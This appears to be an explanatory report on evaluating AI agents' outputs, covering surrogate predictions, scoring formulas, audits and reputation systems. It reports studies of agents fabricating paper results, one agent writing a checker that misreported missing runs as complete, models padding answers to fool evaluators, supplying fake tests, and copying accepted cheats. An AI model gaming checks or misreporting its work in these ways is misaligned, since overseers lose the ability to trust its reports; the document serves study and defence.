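The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority of human raters, so if those raters reward length or flattery, a judge can meet the target by rewarding them too. The method also relies on disagreement becoming less common as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this may not hold in practice and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

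Escalated cases can't replace a random audit, because the judge escalates only when it is unsure. If the judge escalates most of an agent's difficult work, leaving those cases out of the agent's average will make the agent look too good, so the average should include the human verdicts on them.

### Predicting results that take months

Some evidence takes a long time to collect, no matter how much a team spends. It takes a year to find out whether a patch stays in use that long, and by then the team may have replaced the agent that wrote it. Economists have a similar problem with job training, whose effects on employment can take many years to measure.

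Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a prediction of the late one. For an AI agent, the method would work like this:

1. Take old patches whose early signals and one-year results are both known.
2. Use them to estimate the chance that a patch with given early signals is still in use after a year. This predicted value is the surrogate index.
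3. Assign new tasks at random to the old agent or the new one, and record the early signals.
4. Calculate the index for each new patch, and compare the two agents' averages.

The table gives invented figures, with each patch in one category after two weeks.

| Result after two weeks | Old data: still in use after a year | Old agent's new patches | New agent's patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug report, and other work builds on it | 80% | 25% | 40% |
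| No bug report, and nothing builds on it | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Bug report | 20% | 25% | 15% |

The old agent's index is 0.25 × 80% + 0.50 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. The new agent's is 57.5%. So after two weeks, the method predicts that the new agent will improve one-year use by 7.5 percentage points. The old data determine how much each early signal counts, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand.

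Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one of the four sites, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. With the first six quarters of data, the prediction came close to the measured long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but the sites were running similar programs in the same state. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor far more than these sites differed from each other.

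### How a new model can break the prediction

The surrogate index relies on three assumptions. In the agent example, they are:

- **Fair comparison.** The two agents' tasks must be alike, apart from differences that the analysis accounts for. Random assignment ensures this. If developers give the new agent only easy tasks, its early signals will look better for that reason.
- **Surrogacy.** The choice of agent must not help predict the late result once the early signals are known. Two patches with the same early signals must have the same chance of lasting, whichever agent wrote them.
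- **Comparability.** Patches with the same early signals must last about as long now as they did in the old data.

A new agent can easily violate surrogacy. Suppose it avoids obvious bugs but makes subtle design mistakes that cause trouble only after several months. Among its patches without an early bug report, 60% of those that other work builds on are still in use after a year, instead of 80%, and 35% of the rest are, instead of 50%. Its true one-year figure is then 43%, not the 57.5% that the index predicted, which makes it 7 points worse than the old agent instead of 7.5 points better.

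Comparability can fail even if both agents write the same code as before. If cheap AI labor leads teams to rewrite their software more often, patches may not last as long, whatever their quality. If the one-year figure fell by 10 points in every category, both agents' forecasts would be 10 points too high, but the predicted difference between them would still be right. So comparisons between agents are sometimes safer than predictions of how long their work will last.

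A team can't detect a failure of surrogacy from the early signals alone, because the new agent has no late results yet. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early signals that have predicted late results in several studies. A team could do the same across successive models. It could also predict an intermediate result, such as use after three months, from the old data. If the new agent's patches do worse than predicted at three months, the team has good reason to distrust the one-year forecast.

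Late results that have already arrived come from older outputs, and often from older models, so they are not a random audit of current work. The survival curves described earlier have the same weakness.

### Revising an assessment as evidence of use arrives

We should update the probability that an output is good as we learn how long it lasts. In the patch example, the probability is 86% after a positive rating, an approval and a test pass. If later use is conditionally independent of these signals, the probability could change as follows.

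| What is known about later use | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the patch is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.00 | 86% |
| Still in use after 10 days | 1.09 | 87% |
| Still in use after 90 days | 3.60 | 96% |
| Removed within 90 days | 0.13 | 44% |

Each new observation of use replaces the previous one. A patch that has lasted 90 days has also lasted 10, so multiplying both ratios would count the first ten days twice. The error gets worse with frequent updates. If a program applied the 90-day ratio again on day 91, the probability would rise from 96% to 99%, although one more day of use adds almost no evidence.

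The ratio of 0.13 is an average over all removals, but the reason for a removal also matters. The probability should fall far below 44% if the maintainers removed the patch because it corrupted data, and stay close to 86% if they dropped the whole feature for business reasons.

When a team revises its probabilities, it should keep the original ones with their dates. Otherwise it can't check whether patches first given an 86% chance of being good turned out to be good 86% of the time. This check still needs audits, because even a patch that lasts a year may be bad. Auditing a random sample of patches from a year earlier, including some that maintainers have since removed, would show how well the early signals predicted quality and how much information continued use adds to those signals.

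## Turning the evidence into one assessment, and what happens when agents aim for it

With enough audits, an evaluator can give each output a calibrated probability of being good. Many websites and companies can't afford that many audits, so they choose a scoring formula by hand. The formula determines which faults an output can have and still score well. Once agents can see their scores, the formula also affects what they produce.

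### Sums, gates and profiles

The simplest formula is a weighted sum, which puts every signal on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Here are two invented patches, with a weight of 0.25 for each signal.

| | User rating | Agent review | Tests | Later use | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Patch B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

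Patch A fails every test, but its other scores make up for that, and the two patches tie. Giving the tests half the total weight would lower patch A to 0.4. But a patch that failed every test could still get 0.5 if its other scores were perfect, so a larger weight only increases the penalty for failing. A sum makes sense for qualities that people would trade against each other, such as speed and readability.

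A gate is a condition that an output must meet before any other signal counts. The patch example also added up points, based on likelihood ratios, but it set no limit on how many points a failure could subtract. The more reliably a failure identifies bad work, the more points it subtracts. A gate is the extreme case, in which no amount of praise can make up for a failure. Using a gate is reasonable for invented data, but less reasonable for ordinary tests, which reject 5% of good patches in the example. If five gates each let through 95% of good outputs and their errors are independent, only 77% of good outputs pass all five.

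A profile reports each signal separately and lets the reader weigh them. Someone who wants to run a patch tonight can look at the tests, and someone choosing a library for the next five years can look at later use. But a profile can't rank a thousand outputs, and a hurried reader may average the signals.

These forms work well together. A few gates can remove outputs with disqualifying faults, a score can rank the rest, and a published profile lets readers see what went into the score.

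### Gates for research papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used gates to judge papers by AI agents. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 published or recent papers. For each one they described a follow-up project that they believed nobody had published, and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit. (These are the papers whose numbers Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced to the agents' files.)

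A paper is valid only if it passes three gates:

- **Integrity.** The work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- **Completeness.** The agent has supplied the required paper, code and records.
- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, applies the three gates independently, so good science can't make up for an invented result. None of the 135 papers passed all three, and 114 failed the integrity gate. The most common violations were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent never did (68).

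For four of the agents, the table compares the share of individual conditions each one met with the share of its papers that passed the integrity gate.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Project conditions met | Papers meeting every integrity condition | Papers meeting at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 73% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 27% | 60% |
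| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 40% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0% | 0% |

A weighted sum of the first two columns would give GPT-6 Astra about 90%, although none of its papers was valid. The ranking also depends on the formula, because Claude Opus 5.5 met more integrity conditions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer of its papers were free of violations.

Strict gates can reject a good paper because of one wrong verdict by the judge. If a paper had to meet 50 conditions and the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each one, a paper that met them all would still be rejected 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by judging every condition four times, but repetition doesn't remove an error that the judge makes consistently. The judge is also the model that wrote the highest-scoring papers, so it may have favored its own work.

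A gate that everyone fails also can't show who came closest. Lee and colleagues therefore report a looser version that requires meeting only 90% of the conditions. Under that version, 27% of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the sufficiency gate. The looser standard is useful for tracking progress but poor for checking integrity, since a paper with a fabricated main result could still pass. An evaluator could instead apply the strict standard to a short list of fatal faults and score the other conditions.

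Agents can't be trusted to apply such gates to their own work. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but launched them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launcher instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs were missing.

*FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers, and its review standard also includes an integrity audit. Reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw data to look for eight kinds of failure, such as references that don't exist or don't support the claim they're cited for.

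### A status for every claim

A paper usually contains several claims, and they rarely have the same support. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that agents' work should come as a list of claims, each with the checks it has passed and what remains unchecked. They distinguish mechanical checks, judgment by agents and judgment by people. An invented paper about a scheduling algorithm might have this profile:

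| Claim | Mechanical check | Agents' judgment | People's judgment | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm always finds a valid schedule | Lean accepts the proof | The formal statement matches the text | None | Whether an expert agrees that it matches |
| It is 12% faster than the old one | A rerun gave 11% | The comparison is fair | None | Other hardware |
| Nobody has published it before | None | No match in open papers | None | Journals behind a paywall |

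An average would hide the differences between these claims. A reader who only needs valid schedules can rely on the first even if the third turns out to be wrong.

The status has to record which version of a check was used, because checks can be faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimization problems. In a later audit, agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After a repair, 188 of the old bounds still passed, and a new run certified 203. None of the withdrawn bounds turned out to be false, but their certificates no longer proved them.

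Each field would decide which kinds of claim it accepts without a person's judgment. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest basing that decision on random audits of the agents' reviews, with published error rates, and repeating the audits when the models change. If agents judge a kind of claim as well as people do, the field can stop requiring a person's judgment for it, and can require it again if a later audit finds that the agents do worse.

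### Traxia's scoring rule

Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, proposes a publishing system where AI agents write papers, review them and build reputations. Every paper gets a single "Epistemic Confidence Score":

score = 0.40 × stated confidence + 0.35 × reproducibility + 0.25 × trace completeness

Stated confidence is the average midpoint of the confidence intervals the author attaches to its claims. Reproducibility is the share of replications that succeeded, with more weight for those closer to the original method. It is 0.5 if nobody has tried to replicate the work. Trace completeness is the share of claims with a full chain of reasoning that a program can check.

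Dogah's worked example is a study of social media use and depression among students in Ghana. Its claims have an average confidence of 0.796, nobody has replicated it and every claim has a complete trace. The score is 0.318 + 0.175 + 0.25, or 0.743. If a first replication failed, the score would drop to 0.57.

The largest weight therefore goes to the author's opinion of its own work. A paper whose only replication failed can rank above one that nobody has tried to replicate. If both have complete traces, the first scores 0.40 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.65 when its author claims total certainty, and the second scores 0.20 + 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.625 when its author states a confidence of 0.5. Traxia's reviewers are supposed to check whether the stated confidence is accurate, but under the formula, overstating it raises the score.

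Stated confidence could still be useful if the system scored it against what happened later. One established method sets a penalty of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it doesn't. An author who believes a claim has a 70% chance of being right would expect a lower penalty for saying 70% (0.21) than for saying 100% (0.30), and so would have a reason to report their confidence honestly.

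An agent can also raise its trace score by writing many formally valid but empty steps, which Dogah calls "trace inflation". Dogah proposes rewarding reviewers with reputation for finding such steps, penalizing agents that vouched for the paper, and giving traces less weight in fields where inflating them is easy. Dogah's paper reports no empirical results, so nobody knows how well these defenses would work.

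### Whether the weights matter

Dogah calls the weights defaults that later research should adjust, and argues that moderate changes wouldn't reverse rankings. The order of two papers is supposed to stay the same for weights of 0.3–0.5 for confidence, 0.25–0.45 for reproducibility and 0.15–0.35 for traces, as long as the differences between the papers' components add up to more than 0.05.

A simple example shows that this is wrong.

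| | Confidence | Reproducibility | Trace | Score with default weights | Score with weights 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| Paper 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

The components differ by 0.85 in total, far more than 0.05, and both sets of weights are within the ranges. But paper 1 wins with the first set of weights and clearly loses with the second.

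The claim is wrong because large differences in opposite directions make a ranking fragile. Moving 0.1 of weight from confidence to reproducibility lowers paper 1's score by 0.04 and raises paper 2's by 0.04. Paper 1 was ahead by less than 0.01, so this swing of 0.08 puts paper 2 ahead.

The correct test compares the lead with the largest possible swing. For each component, subtract paper 2's value from paper 1's, which gives 0.4, −0.4 and −0.05. With weights that can each move by 0.1 and must add up to 1:

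largest swing = 0.1 × (largest difference − smallest difference)

For these papers it is 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.08. A lead above 0.08 would hold under any weights in the ranges, and a lead above 0.2 would hold for any two papers. Anyone who publishes a ranking based on hand-picked weights could run this test on each pair of neighboring entries and report the pairs that fail it as ties.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

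Scoring an agent, rather than one output, also requires deciding which past work should count. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a marketplace where agents bid for software tasks. Each agent has a separate record for each kind of task instead of one reputation score, and each result is stored with a grade for how strong the check was. Passing an automated scan counts for less than passing a test suite, which counts for less than passing review by an expert who tries to break the code.

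In AgentReputation's example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. It has also done ten security audits, which only automated scanners checked. Agent β has 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts checked all 30 audits. A single score would favor α for its longer record and higher success rate. AgentReputation excludes the debugging record and selects β.

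That seems the right choice, but dividing the evidence makes each estimate less certain. With only 30 audits, β's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%, and finer categories would each contain even fewer results. Ignoring debugging also seems too strict, since an agent that can't find ordinary bugs probably can't find security flaws either. A statistical model could give related work a little weight, and reduce that weight as direct evidence builds up.

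AgentReputation, like Traxia, proposes a design but reports no experiments. Chishti and colleagues only rank checks from weaker to stronger and leave open how to measure their strength. An audit could measure a check's strength by estimating its likelihood ratio, and the check's weight should depend on that ratio.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Whatever the formula, people tend to pick the outputs with the highest scores. Those scores are too high on average, even if the formula has no bias, because some outputs score highest partly by luck. The same is true of the best of many variants on a leaderboard.

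Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error both follow a normal distribution and are independent, then:

expected quality above average = reliability × score above average

When half the variance in scores is error, an output that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points above average in quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much the highest score among several outputs overstates that output's quality. The table applies the formula to outputs whose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1.

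| Outputs to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Choosing from more outputs still produces better winners here. It also makes their scores more misleading.

The problem is worse when some scores are less reliable than others, because the least reliable ones fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. An output that scores 3 points above average on a scale with a reliability of 0.3 has an expected quality 0.9 points above average. One that scores 2 points above average with a reliability of 0.8 has an expected quality 1.6 points above average, so it should rank higher.

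In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in Qwen models that revised their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tried them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then compared the final score on those questions with accuracy on 600 questions that weren't used for selection. The final score was 13–20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions and 1–5 points too high with 256.

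Much of the apparent progress was luck. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of new versions were better than the ones they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't produce better final results than keeping whichever version scored higher. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions did remove the bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The same remedy works for any ranking, so after choosing the winners, an evaluator should score them again with evidence that wasn't used to choose them.

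### When agents optimize the score

In the table above, more searching led to better outputs because the errors in the scores were random. An agent that receives its score and tries again can learn what causes errors in its favor and produce more of it. Its score then keeps rising after its quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. This over-optimization can happen with any signal.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could calculate both an imperfect checker's score and the true quality of each step. In one case the model learned to pad its answers. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

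One defense is to combine several judges, so that a trick has to work on all of them. In an early test, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) combined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The groups reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. They worked better when their members had been trained separately from the first stage than when they differed only in the last stage. Even then, some tricks worked on every member because all the members made similar errors.

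*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As more reward models are added to a group, training on their average score approaches the best achievable result only if their errors cancel out. If they share a bias, training converges on a model that satisfies that bias.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small model on school mathematics, using an AI evaluator's estimate of whether each answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, even though they gave the evaluator no correct answers. When they continued training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and describe it as the only logical conclusion.

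Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still declined because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the questions worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the questions and fell only slightly with 1%. The experiments used small models and questions with one correct number, so the 1% figure may not carry over to patches or papers.

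Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested a milder form of optimization in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, in which judges pick the best of 32 answers to a mathematics problem. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and they overstated the winner's quality less. No other way of combining the five, including CARE, clearly beat a plain average. The test was hard for judges because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

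Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share, so detecting one requires evidence from outside the panel.

### Where to spend the audits

Random audits are the right way to estimate how often a judge is wrong, but they don't automatically stop agents from exploiting it. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a cheat that nobody catches and loses *F* points for one that an audit catches. If audits cover 10% of outputs, cheating has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × *F*, which is positive whenever *F* is below 9. If an audit only takes back the undeserved point, *F* is 0 and the agent still gains an average of 0.9 points per cheat.

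Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a similar pattern in training. Their model solved programming problems and had already learned to cheat in about a quarter of its attempts by supplying fake tests. An expensive check could detect this, but the budget covered only a third of the passing attempts. They compared several ways to allocate these checks, applying the same penalty to every cheat they caught.

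| Which passing attempts the researchers audited | Cheating late in training |
|---|---|
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |
| Groups of attempts at the same problem, at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passing attempts first | Near zero |

The targeted audits needed only about half as many checks. They worked because the training method rewards an attempt for doing better than other attempts at the same problem. An attempt that passes by cheating when nearly all the others fail gets the largest reward, so catching it makes the most difference.

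Targeted audits did better than random ones only when a caught cheat received a lower reward than an ordinary failure. In a second experiment, random audits with a much larger penalty did reduce cheating, but the model's final accuracy was 6–12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits.

Targeting, however, only works against cheating that the evaluator looks for. In simulations with a small neural network, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that audits suppressed cheating only to the extent that they covered the kinds of cheats the network used. An evaluator therefore needs both a random sample, to discover new tricks and measure how common they are, and targeted checks, to deter the known ones.

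### How cheating spreads between agents

In the cases so far, each agent had to discover a trick for itself, but agents that share their work can also copy tricks from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how often this happens.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rules. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually with labels showing which the system had accepted.

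| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is very large. Even rejected cheats spread, presumably because other agents learned from them how to pass the faulty test.

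Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty file and didn't see the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

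Some of the cheating carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labeled as accepted, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

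Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system run hidden tests before it labels anything as accepted.

These rates may not hold for ordinary work. Unlike most tests, the ones in these experiments could not be passed honestly. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the setting.

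The experiments show that an agent's false-positive rate, which is how often its bad work passes, depends on the other agents it works with. A rate measured while the agent works alone may be far too low for the same agent in a team. Passes within a team are also not independent, since twenty of them may all rely on the same copied trick.

### Mutual endorsement, fake identities and floods

Reputation systems count endorsements, such as approvals, citations and votes, and agents can supply these to each other. Ten approvals from accounts that one person controls are no more informative than one. Traxia counts a citation at a tenth of its value if the same agent or the same affiliated researcher is behind both papers. A hundred such citations still count as ten, so the discount is weak protection when a paper costs a few dollars to write, although each paper would first have to pass Traxia's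 review. The discount also doesn't apply when two people agree to have their agents cite each other.

Assigning reviewers at random, as Chishti and colleagues suggest for important tasks, makes agreements to approve each other's work less useful. If 10% of reviewers belong to a group that approves its members' work, and an output needs approval from two of three randomly assigned reviewers, the group controls the decision only 2.8% of the time. But this protection depends on how hard it is to create accounts. If the group uses fake accounts to grow to half of all reviewers, it controls half of the decisions.

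Both proposals therefore try to back identities with something that can be lost. In Traxia, someone who vouches for an agent's origins stakes some of their own reputation, and AgentReputation requires a deposit that an agent can lose. Neither can rule out fraud. Dogah describes an agent with an invented history and an accomplice who vouches for it as an open problem. Deposits also make it harder for honest newcomers to start.

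Agents can also submit more work than anyone can review. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, warn that this could help an author even if every extra paper fails, because many conferences accept a roughly constant share of submissions:

acceptance rate for genuine papers = usual rate × (1 + worthless papers ÷ genuine papers)

A conference that accepts 25% of 4,000 genuine papers takes 1,000. If someone submits another 2,000 worthless papers and the conference still accepts 25% of the total, it takes 1,500. If reviewers reject all the worthless papers, the acceptance rate for genuine ones rises to 37.5%. Shan and colleagues present this tactic as a threat and don't report that anyone has used it.

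A website that features the top 10% of agents' outputs has the same weakness, because adding bad outputs helps others reach the top 10%. A fixed standard avoids this. Reviewers would still have to spend time on the bad outputs, so a site may also need quick automatic checks before review and a limit on submissions per accountable person.

Random audits and hidden checks help against all of these tactics because they don't depend on what other agents say about an output. Agents shouldn't be able to choose the auditor. When an audit finds a fault, the system should withdraw the reputation the output earned for its author and for everyone who endorsed it.
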